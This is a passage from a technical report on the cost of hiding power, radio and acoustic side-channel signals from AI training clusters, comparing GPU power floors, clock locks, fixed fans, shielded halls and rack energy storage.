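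*A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, from Oracle's cloud division, describes a method that avoids the regular pauses. A program repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and measures how long it takes. The program can add work when the task finishes quickly, because the GPU is idle, and stops adding work when the task slows down, because training needs the GPU. It reacts within about 5 milliseconds, but it needs its own CPU thread for each GPU, and engineers have to calibrate it for each type of machine. Oracle reports minimal loss of performance but gives no figure.

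Meta chose a program that does dummy work all the time. Triggering the work at particular events would have required large changes to PyTorch, its training framework, and Meta's power monitoring was too slow to trigger it instead. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program sends a continuous stream of instructions to the tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices. It keeps its data in the chip's registers, so it doesn't compete with training for memory. It times its own instructions and stops running in any part of the chip where they slow down. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200 and slows training by less than 3%. In a test on a cluster that filled a whole region of data centres, the power pulses from training disappeared.

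That result is encouraging for the grid, but it is little evidence of what a sensor next to one rack could detect. If the GPUs computed at their 1,020-watt cap and the dummy work held them at 800 watts during pauses, each GPU's power would still drop by 220 watts at every pause. If the GPUs paused for a fifth of the time and would otherwise draw 240 watts during pauses, holding them at 800 watts would add 13% to their energy use.

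Choukse and colleagues found that hardware and software power floors use similar amounts of extra energy, so the main difference in cost is the slowdown. In the hypothetical cluster, a 3% loss of throughput costs $3.3 million a year and a 5% loss costs $5.5 million, compared with $1.1 million for the electricity used by a 90% floor. These slowdowns are upper limits, so the real cost may be lower. But a software floor's slowdown would cost less than its electricity only if it were below about 1%.

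Software is also a weaker defence against leaks. A program that takes 5 milliseconds to react cannot fill dips that malware creates hundreds or thousands of times a second, as the attack in *PowerHammer* did. Meta's program may respond faster because it is always running, but malware with root access could stop it. Meta's engineers turn it on with a single environment variable, which makes it easy to deploy and to disable. The hardware floor reacts faster, and an operator can keep its controls outside the server's operating system.

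### Why the floor has to stay on when the cluster is idle

Training clusters sit idle when machines fail, when jobs restart from a checkpoint, and when new jobs wait for data or for engineers to finish preparing them. Jensen and colleagues say that checkpoints, restarts and faults cause large drops in power every few minutes.

Utilities accept a low power draw as long as the change is gradual, so the grid feature ramps power down during a long pause. But a server still holds passwords, keys and model weights when no job is running, and malware on it can still create a signal. That signal is easier to read than during training, because no job is changing the power at the same time.

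Ramping down could even help the malware. A burst of work on an idle GPU might turn the floor back on, and the GPU would then hold that power for the length of the stop delay before slowly ramping down. Malware could therefore trigger a large rise in power at any time. If the whole cycle takes a minute, malware can send one bit a minute by either triggering it or not, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four hours. A longer stop delay would slow the leak but not prevent it.

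To prevent this, the operator has to hold the power floor at all times, even when the GPUs are idle. The cost depends on how much time they spend idle and how little power they would draw then without the floor.

### How much power idle GPUs use

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power draw of 756 NVIDIA GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. An L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU, drew about 35 watts when no program was loaded, a state they call deep idle, and about 110 watts when a program was loaded but the GPU was doing almost nothing.

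The newer B200 uses more. Its reported energy use during a 44-second wait with a program loaded works out to an average of about 220 watts, or 22% of its 1,000-watt rating, which is close to the 20% in the worked example.

A loaded GPU draws high power even while it waits, because its firmware keeps the clock up so that the GPU can resume quickly. In one test, neither the clock nor the power dropped during a wait of 2,048 seconds (34 minutes). Locking the clock would have a similar effect, so a power floor would add less to the power use of a cluster whose clocks are already locked.

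Lei and colleagues found that in jobs of two hours or more, GPUs spent 24% of their time in deep idle and another 15% loaded but inactive. In training jobs, GPUs were inactive for 13% of the time after the program had loaded, and this inactive time accounted for 6% of the energy. The study counted only waits of at least five seconds, so it leaves out most of the short pauses for exchanging gradients, which a power floor also has to fill.

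Over the month, the GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at constant full TDP. Holding a 90% floor throughout would have raised that to at least 90%, increasing energy use by at least 116%. Even a 65% floor would have increased it by at least 56%.

These figures are too pessimistic for a company that trains one large model on a dedicated cluster. A university cluster runs many small experiments, and some of its GPUs serve models to users and sit idle for long periods between requests. Lei and colleagues also note that several of the GPU types they studied lack NVIDIA's fast direct links and rely more on slower connections. A dedicated cluster is probably idle for much less than 39% of the time. The next table shows how the cost grows with idle time, assuming the same training pattern and an idle draw of 20% of TDP.

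| Share of time idle | 90% floor during training only | 90% floor throughout | 65% floor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| 10% | 16.2% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| 25% | 15.4% | 41% | 26% |
| 40% | 14.4% | 62% | 40% |

If the hypothetical cluster is idle 10% of the time, a 90% power floor costs about $1.1 million a year if used only during training and $1.6 million if always on. The extra half a million dollars is small compared with the cost of the cluster. At 40% idle time, the always-on floor would cost about $4 million a year, but a company with that much idle time would waste far more on unused hardware.

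### Cheaper ways to cover idle time

The hardware may not be able to hold the floor indefinitely, since its stop delay is measured in milliseconds and has an upper limit. When no job is running, software can hold the floor instead by running dummy calculations. The main disadvantage of this method is that it slows training, which doesn't matter when the cluster is idle, but an operator would still have to protect the program from malware.

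Useful work could replace some of the dummy calculations. Between large training jobs, an operator might test finished models or process data, and use dummy calculations only to make up the rest of the power floor. Choukse and colleagues considered running a lower-priority job for this purpose during training itself. They point out that the software would have to save and restore that job's state each time, which delays the smoothing and can slow the main job. The gaps between training jobs are longer, so using them avoids most of this difficulty.

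For gaps that the operator plans, switching the servers off is cheaper and safer than holding a power floor. A server without power can't send anything, and the timing of the shutdown leaks nothing if malware can't influence it. This would suit a week of maintenance but not a ten-minute restart, because booting thousands of servers takes time and some may fail to come back.

Power floors don't cover unplanned restarts, because a GPU can't hold a floor while its server is rebooting. Malware that can crash a server can therefore produce a visible dip in power. It could send only one signal every few minutes from each server, and repeated crashes would attract the engineers' attention. An operator could slow it further by keeping a crashed server off until somebody has examined it, but this would leave more hardware idle.

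### Wear on the hardware

Sources disagree about how long the GB200's power-burning circuit lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but add that real use will give a better picture. Oracle puts the life of NVIDIA's built-in smoothing at one to two years, depending on use, and concludes that it is not a practical long-term solution.

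Security use would wear out the circuit faster than grid use. Wear depends on how often the feature operates and how much energy it burns. With 10% idle time, an always-on 90% floor burns 56% more energy than one that runs only during training. If wear were proportional to the energy burned, leaving the floor always on would shorten a two-year circuit life to about 15 months.

Replacing a worn-out circuit with software could cost more than the electricity the circuit used. Suppose the circuit lasts two years and the operator then uses software for the remaining three years of the GPU's life, with a 3% slowdown. Averaged over five years, that slowdown costs $2 million a year in the hypothetical cluster, compared with $1.1 million for the floor's electricity. Using dummy calculations during idle time would make the circuit last longer, and so would a lower floor matched to a locked clock. The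 circuit's estimated life ranges from one year to five, so an operator should get a firm figure from NVIDIA before relying on the feature.

### The extra heat

All the power that a floor burns turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more power. Ardestani and colleagues planned for 300 kilowatts of cooling and other mechanical equipment for every 2.7 megawatts of computing equipment, or 11%. In the worked example, a 90% floor on a 1,200-watt GPU burns 168 watts on average, and cooling at that ratio raises this to about 187 watts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs $164 per GPU per year.

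Including cooling does not change the percentages much, because it increases the power added by the floor and the GPU's ordinary draw by the same proportion. The 11% is a planning figure for the site's peak demand, and the cooling equipment uses less power in cool weather.

The chips also get warmer. Their temperature follows the average power, which the 90% floor raises from 84 to 98% of TDP. A chip that ran 40°C hotter than its coolant would now run about 47°C hotter than it. Unless the operator increases the flow of air or liquid, some GPUs may begin to throttle, and the operator would have to lock the clocks at a lower speed. An operator should therefore choose the floor first and test the clock and fan settings with it on.

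A floor doesn't raise the site's peak demand, so it needs no larger grid connection, but it may leave less room to run faster. Circuit breakers tolerate short overloads, and Ardestani and colleagues explain that sites can therefore plan for power averaged over time. This is partly why Meta could raise its GPU limit and gain 2 to 3% in performance. A floor raises the average by filling the dips, so a site with little spare power might have to give up part of that gain. In the hypothetical cluster, a 2% loss would cost $2.2 million a year, twice as much as the floor's electricity.

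### What changes with newer hardware

NVIDIA offers the floor only on Blackwell GPUs, such as the GB200, and later generations. Clusters of H100s or older GPUs have to use software instead and accept whatever slowdown it causes.

On the GB300, the GB200's successor, NVIDIA moved part of the power smoothing from the GPU to the rack's power supply, where capacitors absorb short dips without burning energy. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the GPU still has a power burner for longer drops. Software turns it on when average power falls to idle levels, then tapers it off if the work doesn't resume. The capacitors store 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 1,000-watt shortfall for 65 milliseconds. A pause of a second or more would exceed their capacity, so the energy saved depends on how long the pauses in the job's steps last.

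An operator can count on that saving only if the listener is outside the rack. The capacitors steady the current the rack draws from the building, but NVIDIA's measurements show that power still fluctuates on the GPUs' side of the supply. To defeat a sensor close to the servers, the GPUs would still have to burn power during every dip, so the GB200's energy figures remain the better guide to the cost.

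## What shielding and energy storage cost

A developer can spend money on the building and its power supply instead of constraining the chips. A metal shield around the hall stops radio leaks, and energy storage fills short dips in power without burning electricity. For a new liquid-cooled hall of 100 megawatts, a shield would probably cost $35 million to $100 million, and the parts for storage about $35 million. The shield makes a clock lock largely unnecessary against radio receivers outside the building. Sound and slow changes in current still get out, so the developer would also need fixed fan speeds and some way to steady the power.

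### How a shielded room works

A metal sheet reflects most of a radio wave that hits it and absorbs much of the rest. A shielded room is enclosed in metal on every side, including the floor and roof. Waves escape through any gap, so builders weld or clamp every seam and treat every opening.

Shielding effectiveness is how much the box weakens a signal, in decibels:

*SE* = 10 × log₁₀(*P*₁/*P*₂),

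where *P*₁ is the power a receiver would pick up without the shield and *P*₂ the power it picks up with it. A shield of 50 dB cuts the power by a factor of 100,000, and one of 100 dB by a factor of ten billion. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so 50 dB shortens a receiver's range about 300-fold. The researcher who picked up a graphics card's signal from 50 feet away would have had to move the antenna to within about two inches. A spy with a better antenna and more patience could do better, which is a reason to build for 100 dB.

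NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a specification from the US Navy's construction command, sets a default of 100 dB of shielding against radio waves from 50 megahertz to 10 gigahertz. That range includes the clock frequencies of GPUs.

Doors are among the most vulnerable parts of a shielded room. Rows of springy metal fingers keep the door in electrical contact with its frame all the way round, and dirt, oil or paint on them lets signals through. Busy entrances often have two doors, interlocked so that only one can open at a time.

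Air enters through a metal honeycomb. A radio wave fades quickly in a tube narrower than about half its wavelength, losing roughly 30 dB for each tube width it travels. Cells a little more than three times as deep as they are wide therefore provide 100 dB of attenuation. At 10 gigahertz, half a wavelength is 1.5 centimetres, so the cells must be narrower than that.

The same rule applies to coolant pipes. Waves above about 600 megahertz could travel through an empty pipe 30 centimetres wide, so builders fit wide pipes with inserts that divide them into narrow channels. They also weld each metal pipe to the shield all the way round.

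Electrical cables would carry signals through the wall, so each conductor needs a filter that passes the slow mains current and blocks fast changes. Optical fibre contains no conductor, so it needs no filter as long as it enters through a narrow metal tube. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) requires the same parts for buildings that must survive the radio pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most public prices come from that kind of work.

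### What a shield costs per square metre

The most detailed public estimate dates from 1980. IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* priced a shield for a one-storey concrete military building 61 metres long, 18 wide and 6 high. The US Defense Nuclear Agency commissioned the study to keep out the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, but a metal shield also weakens waves travelling outward.

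The table divides their estimates by the building's outer surface of about 3,200 square metres, including floor and roof. The last column adjusts for the roughly 4.3-fold rise in US consumer prices since December 1979. Construction costs don't follow consumer prices exactly, so the results are rough.

| Design | Shield, 1979 prices | Per m², 1979 prices | Per m², today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
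| Welded, new building | $875,000–910,000 | $274–285 | about $1,200 |
| Welded, existing building, inner walls replaced | $1.46–1.52 million | $455–474 | about $2,000 |
| Welded, existing building, inner walls kept | $1.75–1.84 million | $548–576 | about $2,400 |
| Pinned sheets, new building | $340,000 | $106 | about $460 |

For a welded shield inside a new building, ironworkers' wages made up 74% of the estimated cost before the contractor's overhead and profit, and the shielding material only 21%. The engineers had planned separate designs for 30, 60 and 100 dB, but sheets thin enough for the lower targets would have buckled during welding. They chose 3-millimetre steel, which is thick enough for 100 dB, so an operator saves little by asking for a weaker welded shield.

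Avoiding the welding saves much more. The cheapest design fastens overlapping sheets to the concrete with pins fired from a powder-driven tool, then sprays the seams with zinc. But IIT Research Institute had no test results for a whole building made this way, and its engineers doubted that the floor seams would survive heavy loads. Welding the floor would have added about $100,000. Bolted panels also avoid welding, but builders generally use them for about 50 dB of shielding and a service life of ten years or less.

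Shielding an existing building costs much more than shielding a new one because workers have to remove and replace ceilings, ducts, wiring and plumbing. If the inner walls stay, both faces of each wall need steel. In the 1980 estimates, a new shielded building cost about $1.4 million, slightly less than adding a shield to an existing one.

A cluster would also have to stop running during such work. For the hypothetical cluster in the earlier sections, which costs $110 million a year, three months idle would waste about $27 million. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, accordingly lists facility construction among the measures developers must plan years ahead.

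Prices for secure offices are a poor guide to these costs, because a room for classified documents and conversations needs locks, alarms and walls that block speech, but may have no radio shield.

### What changes at 100 megawatts

If a 100-megawatt hall is 100 metres square and 8 metres high, its floor, roof and walls have a total area of 23,200 square metres. Covering them with a welded shield at $1,200 per square metre would cost about $28 million.

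Larger halls need slightly less shield per megawatt. At the same height and power per square metre of floor, a 10-megawatt hall would need 30% more shield per megawatt, because walls make up more of its surface. Packing the computers more tightly has a greater effect, since doubling the power on the same floor halves the shield per megawatt.

The cost of filters depends on current rather than area. At 480 volts, a common supply voltage in US buildings, 100 megawatts of three-phase power requires about 120,000 amperes in each phase, or 360,000 in all. The largest filter in one range from the shielding manufacturer ETS-Lindgren carries 250 amperes, according to DOTmed's *ETS-Lindgren high-performance RF power line filters rated to 250A now available* (2022). The hall would need more than 1,400 of these filters, or about 1,900 if the supply has a neutral wire.

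Few filter prices are public. The distributor ichome lists a 30-ampere filter for shielded rooms, *059.03003.00-C*, at $547, or about $18 an ampere. At that rate, the hall's filters would cost $6.6 million before installation. This estimate shows only the order of magnitude because it rests on one retail price for a small filter, and filters that meet the military standard may cost more.

Moving the transformers inside the shield would greatly reduce the current that needs filtering. At 13,800 volts, a common utility supply voltage, the three phases together carry about 12,600 amperes. But ordinary shielded-room filters can't handle that voltage. Those in ETS-Lindgren's *Single & Dual Line Filters* are limited to 480 volts between lines.

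A shielded hall would be very hard to cool with outside air. NAVFAC's design handbook *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988) limits the air speed through honeycomb vents to about 5 metres a second. If every server needed as much air per unit of heat as NVIDIA's DGX H100, the hall would need 900 square metres of vents for incoming air and another 900 for the exhaust. Together, the vents would equal more than half the area of the hall's walls.

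Water carries the same heat through far smaller openings. If the water warms by 10°C, the hall needs about 2.4 cubic metres a second, which can flow through pipes with a total cross-section of about 1 square metre in each direction. This arrangement suits liquid-cooled racks, as well as air-cooled servers whose air circulates inside the shield and gives up its heat to chilled water.

Size also causes structural problems. A 100-metre length of steel expands by about 36 millimetres when it warms by 30°C, which can split seams. NAVFAC's specification for welded rooms covers enclosures of less than 50 square metres and leaves out the expansion joints that larger ones may need, so a developer would be paying for a custom design.

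The shield and filters cost about $34 million. If the hall costs $10 million a megawatt, including electrical and cooling equipment but not computers, the building costs $1 billion and the shield and filters equal 3.4% of that. The 1980 shield cost almost twice as much as its building, but that building was a plain concrete shell with ordinary services, while a data centre contains far more expensive equipment.

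Industry estimates for protection against electromagnetic pulses are similar or higher. Best EMP Solutions' *Costs for Hardening against Attacks* cites a 2015 talk that put the extra cost at 3–4% for new facilities and a 2020 talk that put it at 5–10%. Caruso, an industry expert, gave 5–8% in Interference Technology's *Data Centers Vulnerable EMPs Say Experts* and about 10% in Data Center Knowledge's *Provide Cloud Services to the Feds Study the Space Weather Threat*. For existing buildings, the 2015 talk gave 10–20% and the 2020 talk gave more than 30%.

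These percentages are rough, and none is backed by a detailed budget. Pulse protection includes surge arresters, which a defence against leaks doesn't need, but the $34 million leaves out design work, filter installation and the special problems of a very large shield. A reasonable range for a new 100-megawatt hall is therefore $35 million to $100 million. For an existing hall, the industry percentages imply $100 million to more than $300 million.

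### Testing and maintenance

Most leaks are invisible, so inspectors run a current through the shield and move a magnetic probe along every seam. A poor weld disturbs the current and produces a stronger reading. Inspectors then place a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other to measure how well the wall blocks the signal. NAVFAC's handbook calls for testing before workers cover the steel, because removing finished walls to repair a seam is slow and expensive. For large projects, it also recommends building a trial room, about 2.4 metres on each side, with samples of all the seams and openings.

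In the 1980 study, inspection and testing during construction added about 5% to the cost of the shield, and upkeep added another 0.8% a year. At the same rate, upkeep of the 100-megawatt hall's shield would be about $220,000 a year.

Doors accounted for more than three quarters of the upkeep. IIT Research Institute allowed for weekly inspections, monthly cleaning and new doors at the main entrance every five years. NAVFAC's factory test requires a door to survive 5,000 openings. At 100 openings a day, a busy entrance would reach that number in less than two months. A staffed data centre should therefore have few entrances and keep spare contact fingers in stock.

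### Shielding racks instead of the hall

Shielding the racks individually takes less metal than shielding the whole hall. If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt hall holds about 770 of them. At 0.6 by 1.2 by 2.3 metres each, their combined surface area is about 7,500 square metres, a third of the hall's.

The openings cancel much of this advantage. With a front and a back door on each rack, the operator would have 1,540 doors to keep clean and test. In the 1980 study, a hinged replacement door cost $2,500 installed, or nearly $11,000 today. Even if a rack door cost half as much, the doors would add about $8 million. Each rack would also need at least three 250-ampere filters, one per phase. The hall would need about 2,300 filters instead of 1,400, because each would run well below its limit. Every rack would need its own treated openings for coolant and fibre as well.

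Using a single shield with 80 dB of attenuation can lower the price of small enclosures, a saving that a welded hall doesn't offer. Lipper (2020), in *Quote for RF Shielded Enclosure*, told a buyer for Brookhaven National Laboratory that this would save about $4,000 on a small wheeled enclosure. A similar saving on each of 770 racks would total about $3 million.

Unlike a shield around the whole hall, shielded racks protect against a receiver inside it, such as an infected phone or a device planted by a technician. They also suit a developer who wants to protect a few machines in an existing building. For a new hall full of equally sensitive machines, one large shield is easier to inspect and maintain, and probably no more expensive.

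### What gets past a radio shield

Sound passes through a shield fairly easily. By default, NAVFAC asks for a sound transmission class of 30, which it describes as minimal. A wall with that rating reduces ordinary noise by roughly 30 dB. A hundred DGX H100 servers, at nearly 99 dB each, together emit about 119 dB. Honeycomb vents block radio waves but let sound through with the air.

Heavier walls and silencers in the ducts would help, but there seems to be no public estimate of their cost for a hall this size. Fixing the fan speeds is probably simpler, and in Meta's liquid-cooled racks it could raise power use by at most 3.5%.

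Slow changes in current pass through the filters, because the filters have to let through mains current at 50 or 60 hertz. ETS-Lindgren therefore specifies 100 dB of attenuation only from 14 kilohertz upwards. A training job's power dips come about once a second or less often, so they reach the building's supply at full strength. The signal in *PowerHammer*, which varied thousands of times a second, could also fall below 14 kilohertz. Filters weaken such signals somewhat, but ETS-Lindgren doesn't guarantee by how much.

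Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the steel itself. A sheet's absorption in decibels is proportional to its thickness and to the square root of the frequency. IIT Research Institute put the absorption of a 1.9-millimetre sheet at about 120 dB at 10 kilohertz. By this rule, 3 millimetres of steel absorbs about 190 dB at that frequency, 19 dB at 100 hertz and only 2 dB at 1 hertz. The EMC Shop's *Shielded Enclosures/Rooms Test Equipment, Systems & Solutions* lists one commercial room as providing 120 dB of shielding against magnetic fields at 5 megahertz but 40 dB at 1 kilohertz. These fields weaken rapidly with distance, so a fence some way outside the wall is a cheap extra defence.

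A shield can therefore replace the clock lock, but not the fixed fan speed or the power floor. It protects against radio leaks better than the clock lock does, because it also blocks emissions caused by changes in load. In *COVID-bit*, those emissions still carried a readable signal after the clock was locked.

### Storing energy instead of burning it

Energy storage charges when the GPUs draw little power and discharges when they draw more, so the building's wiring carries a steadier current without the waste of a power floor.

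NVIDIA's GB300 racks smooth their power draw with capacitors in their power shelves, which hold 65 joules per GPU and take up about half the volume of each power supply. When NVIDIA trained a language model on a rack with these shelves, the peak power drawn from the grid fell by 30%, and most of the rapid variation disappeared. The company is also bringing the shelves to the GB200.

The capacitors are part of the rack's power supply, so an operator doesn't need a separate system. They also lower peaks in power draw, which may leave room for more racks on the same grid connection. But they run out within a fraction of a second, so they don't replace a power floor during longer dips.

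EasyRider, the Stanford prototype that Jensen and colleagues built, covers longer dips with two stages between the rack and the building's supply. In the first stage, capacitors and coils smooth changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds. The second stage is a battery. When sensors detect a change in the rack's current, a circuit immediately charges or discharges the battery to offset it, so the current from the grid moves to its new level over about 30 seconds.

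This smoothing works without software. A program only corrects the battery's charge every few seconds, using currents far smaller than the rack's. Malware on the servers would therefore have no direct way to switch off the smoothing, whereas it could switch off dummy calculations. Batteries that wait for a software command also respond more slowly, because rack monitoring can take up to a second to detect a change.

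The parts for the 10-kilowatt prototype cost $3,500, or $0.35 a watt. At that rate, parts for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's estimated $3.7 million price, and parts for 100 megawatts would cost $35 million. These figures exclude assembly, installation and the maker's profit. Mass production could lower the cost, as could a smaller battery, since the prototype's is much larger than smoothing requires.

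At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a power floor that adds 10.5% to energy use costs about 9 cents a year for each watt, so the parts would pay for themselves in a little under four years. The battery should last longer than that. A model of battery ageing estimated a lifespan of about 60 years based on power measurements from H100 GPUs, and about ten years with deeper and more frequent swings.

Jensen and colleagues also compared EasyRider with dummy calculations on a server with two old Titan X GPUs. EasyRider used 19% less energy, largely because the dummy calculations needed a warm-up of about 41 seconds before training started. That warm-up hardly matters in a job that runs for weeks, where the saving would depend on how long and deep the dips in power are. The 19% figure therefore does not predict the saving on a large cluster.

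The table compares the timescales of the different protections.

| Protection | Changes it smooths | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Power filter of a shielded room | faster than 14,000 cycles a second | slower signals and all training dips |
| GB300 capacitors | up to about 60 milliseconds | longer dips |
| EasyRider's capacitors and coils | up to about 50 milliseconds | longer dips |
| EasyRider's battery | up to about 30 seconds | slower changes |
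| Power floor | dips of any length while it is on | peaks above the floor |

### How much of a signal storage leaves

EasyRider is well suited to countering the fast signals of *PowerHammer*. Its first stage alone reduces current swings that occur 1,000 times a second to about a thousandth of their size, which would cut a signal of a few watts to a few milliwatts.

It is less thorough with the training job's own rhythm. The battery weakens changes above a frequency of

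*f* = *β*/(2π),

where *β* is the fraction of full power by which the grid's supply may change each second. The prototype's *β* is 0.1, so *f* is 0.016 hertz, or about one cycle a minute. A swing once a second is some 60 times faster and therefore comes out about 60 times weaker. If a 130-kilowatt rack drops by 80% once a second, a swing of about 1.7 kilowatts still reaches the building's wiring. The grid can easily tolerate that, but it is hundreds of times larger than the signal in *PowerHammer*.

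The filter in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) is designed to limit how fast a cluster's power changes, not to hide its level, so very slow signals pass through almost unchanged. The paper describes a 40-megawatt cluster whose power fell at up to 193.7 megawatts a second after a fault. In its example, filtering slows such changes to 2 megawatts a second, but an observer still sees the whole drop, spread over many seconds.

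Malware could use this by holding the load high or low for 30 seconds to send each bit. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over two hours.

A different control program might close much of this gap with the same parts. The prototype's battery holds about 7.4 kilowatt-hours, and smoothing uses less than 1% of it. If a 10-kilowatt load dropped by 8 kilowatts, a half-full battery could absorb the surplus for nearly half an hour and keep the draw from the grid constant, provided its cells can charge fast enough. This would cover most restarts, including reboots, when a GPU can't hold a power floor. Once the battery was full, the operator would have to burn power or let the draw fall. Nobody appears to have tested storage this way.

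Like the GB300's capacitors, a rack battery does not protect against a probe inside the rack. One large battery for the whole site would protect even less, because every cable inside the building would still carry the signal. Rack storage therefore works best with a locked rack, or in a hall that only trusted staff may enter.

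## The yearly bill for one cluster, set against shielding

Fixing clocks, fan speeds and power floors on a cluster the size of Meta's would cost about $230 million a year, and the clock lock would account for more than 90% of that. A radio shield built along with the site would cost about $14 million a year. The shield is therefore cheaper than any clock lock that slows training by more than about 0.3%, unless the developer has to stop a running cluster to install it.

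The example cluster has 83,000 GB200 GPUs and a 150-megawatt supply. If every GPU ran all year, the cluster would provide 727 million GPU-hours. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, 1% of that time is worth about $22 million. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, using 10% more electricity at full load costs about $10.5 million. Losing 1% of throughput therefore costs about twice as much as using 10% more electricity, and the gap is wider at current GPU prices.

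### What GPU time and electricity cost

In December 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, listed four GB200 GPUs at $55.08 an hour, or $13.77 each. That was 31% more than the $42.00 listed a year earlier in its *Instance Pricing*. In August, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, listed $10.58 an hour per GPU for blocks of 36 or 72 GPUs reserved in advance.

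Large customers probably pay less than list price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of GPU time, explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* that most rentals are private contracts of six months or more. AI companies rent clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts for four or five years. In March 2026 an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, while CoreWeave's list price for one in December was $8.07.

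Price indexes give a middle figure. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports two indexes of the hourly price of the B200, which uses the same kind of GPU as the GB200. Over three months, one index rose from $6.38 to $8.92 and SemiAnalysis's index rose from $5.52 to $6.62.

The middle estimate uses $6.62 per GPU-hour. A developer who is short of computing power would have to pay roughly the market price to replace lost work. If the developer has GPUs to spare, the cost of owning them is a better measure. A GB200 rack with 72 GPUs costs about $3.7 million, or $1.17 per GPU-hour over five years. The building and electricity bring this to about $1.50, and interest, network equipment and staff could raise it to $2. The low estimate uses $2, and the high estimate uses Amazon's price of $10.58.

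Rents may not stay at this level. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the prices customers pay for AI output fell. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11.

The estimate uses an electricity price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which Jensen and colleagues assume in their cost calculations. Industrial prices vary by region and contract, so a later calculation uses 6 and 15 cents.

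### The bill for each setting

A training cluster is also idle some of the time. If it is idle for 10% of the year, it does $4.33 billion worth of work at $6.62 per GPU-hour, and each 1% of lost throughput costs $43 million.

The baseline is a cluster that caps each GPU at 1,020 watts, as Meta does. While a GPU waits or is idle, it draws 240 watts. Cooling adds 11% to any extra power the GPUs draw. The next table lists the assumptions that differ between the three cases.

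| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput lost to the clock lock | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Power of a locked GPU while computing | 995 W | 940 W | 820 W |
| Share of each step spent waiting | 13% | 20% | 45% |
| Fans' extra power, as a share of the cooling budget in Meta's racks | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Throughput lost to a software floor | none | none | 3% for three years in five |

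The low figure for the clock lock assumes that the operator has already replaced the slowest GPUs, so the rest can run close to their usual speed. The middle and high figures are based on measurements by Braga and colleagues and by Devraj and colleagues. The power figures for a locked GPU come from Meta's projections for the GB200, extended downwards in the high case. The high case also assumes that the power-burning circuit wears out after two years and software has to replace it.

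The power floor equals the power a GPU draws while computing, and it stays on when the cluster is idle. The resulting costs are in millions of dollars a year.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock lock alone | 42 | 212 | 598 |
| Fixed fans alone | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Power floor alone | 14 | 18 | 110 |
| All three together | 56 | 230 | 693 |

Almost all of the cost of locking the clocks is lost work. In the middle case, the lock wastes $217 million worth of GPU time and saves less than $5 million of electricity. Fixing fan speeds costs little because liquid does most of the cooling in these racks.

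The power floor costs $18 million in electricity in the middle case. In the high case, electricity costs $32 million, and the slowdown from the software that replaces the power-burning circuit adds $78 million. How long the circuit lasts therefore matters more than the price of electricity, and Oracle and the engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA disagree about how long that is.

Electricity prices hardly affect the total. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the middle bill for all three settings falls by about $5 million, and at 15 cents it rises by about $7 million.

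### How the settings affect each other

The combined bill is slightly lower than the sum of the separate ones, because locked GPUs draw less power and can have a lower floor. In the middle case, the floor has to hold each GPU at 1,020 watts if its clocks are unlocked, but only 940 watts if they are locked. Electricity for locked GPUs with that floor costs $11 million a year more than the baseline, compared with $18 million more for the floor alone.

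Throughput losses also combine to slightly less than their sum. A 14% loss from the lock and an average 1.8% loss from a software floor leave 0.86 × 0.982 = 84.5% of the original throughput, a total loss of 15.5% rather than 15.8%.

The effect on heat is larger. During training, an unlocked GPU in the middle case averages 864 watts. A floor at 1,020 watts raises the heat it gives off by 18%. If the fans have to move 18% more air, they need about 65% more power, because fan power rises with the cube of airflow. With the lock and the lower floor, the GPU gives off 9% more heat than before, and the fans need about 29% more power.

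Meta's rack budget probably covers the second case, since Ardestani and colleagues planned for GPUs running at 960 watts. Without a clock lock, the operator would have to check that the racks can continuously remove 1,020 watts of heat from every GPU.

### When the site has no power to spare

At a site that uses its whole grid connection, fixing fan speeds costs more in lost GPU capacity than in electricity, because the fans take power that the GPUs could use.

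The site's 150 megawatts supply 83,000 GPUs, or about 1.8 kilowatts each, including a share of the other equipment. In the middle case, fixed fans use an extra 2.2 megawatts, so a new site of the same size could power about 1,200 fewer GPUs. Each year, those GPUs would have done $62 million worth of work and cost about $21 million to own, so the developer loses the difference of $41 million. The fans' electricity costs only $2 million a year.

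An existing site would have to lower each GPU's power limit by 26 watts instead. Meta gained 2 to 3% in performance by raising the limit by 60 watts, so lowering it by 26 watts would reduce performance by about 1.1%, which would cost $47 million a year.

The site avoids this cost if its planners reserved enough power to run the fans at their fixed speed. Meta's five buildings get power through 60 main switchboards, which had an average of 160 kilowatts each to spare, though 13% had less than 50. The fans would add about 36 kilowatts to each switchboard. Most could supply that, but a few with the least spare power might not, and the GPUs they feed could then slow the whole job.

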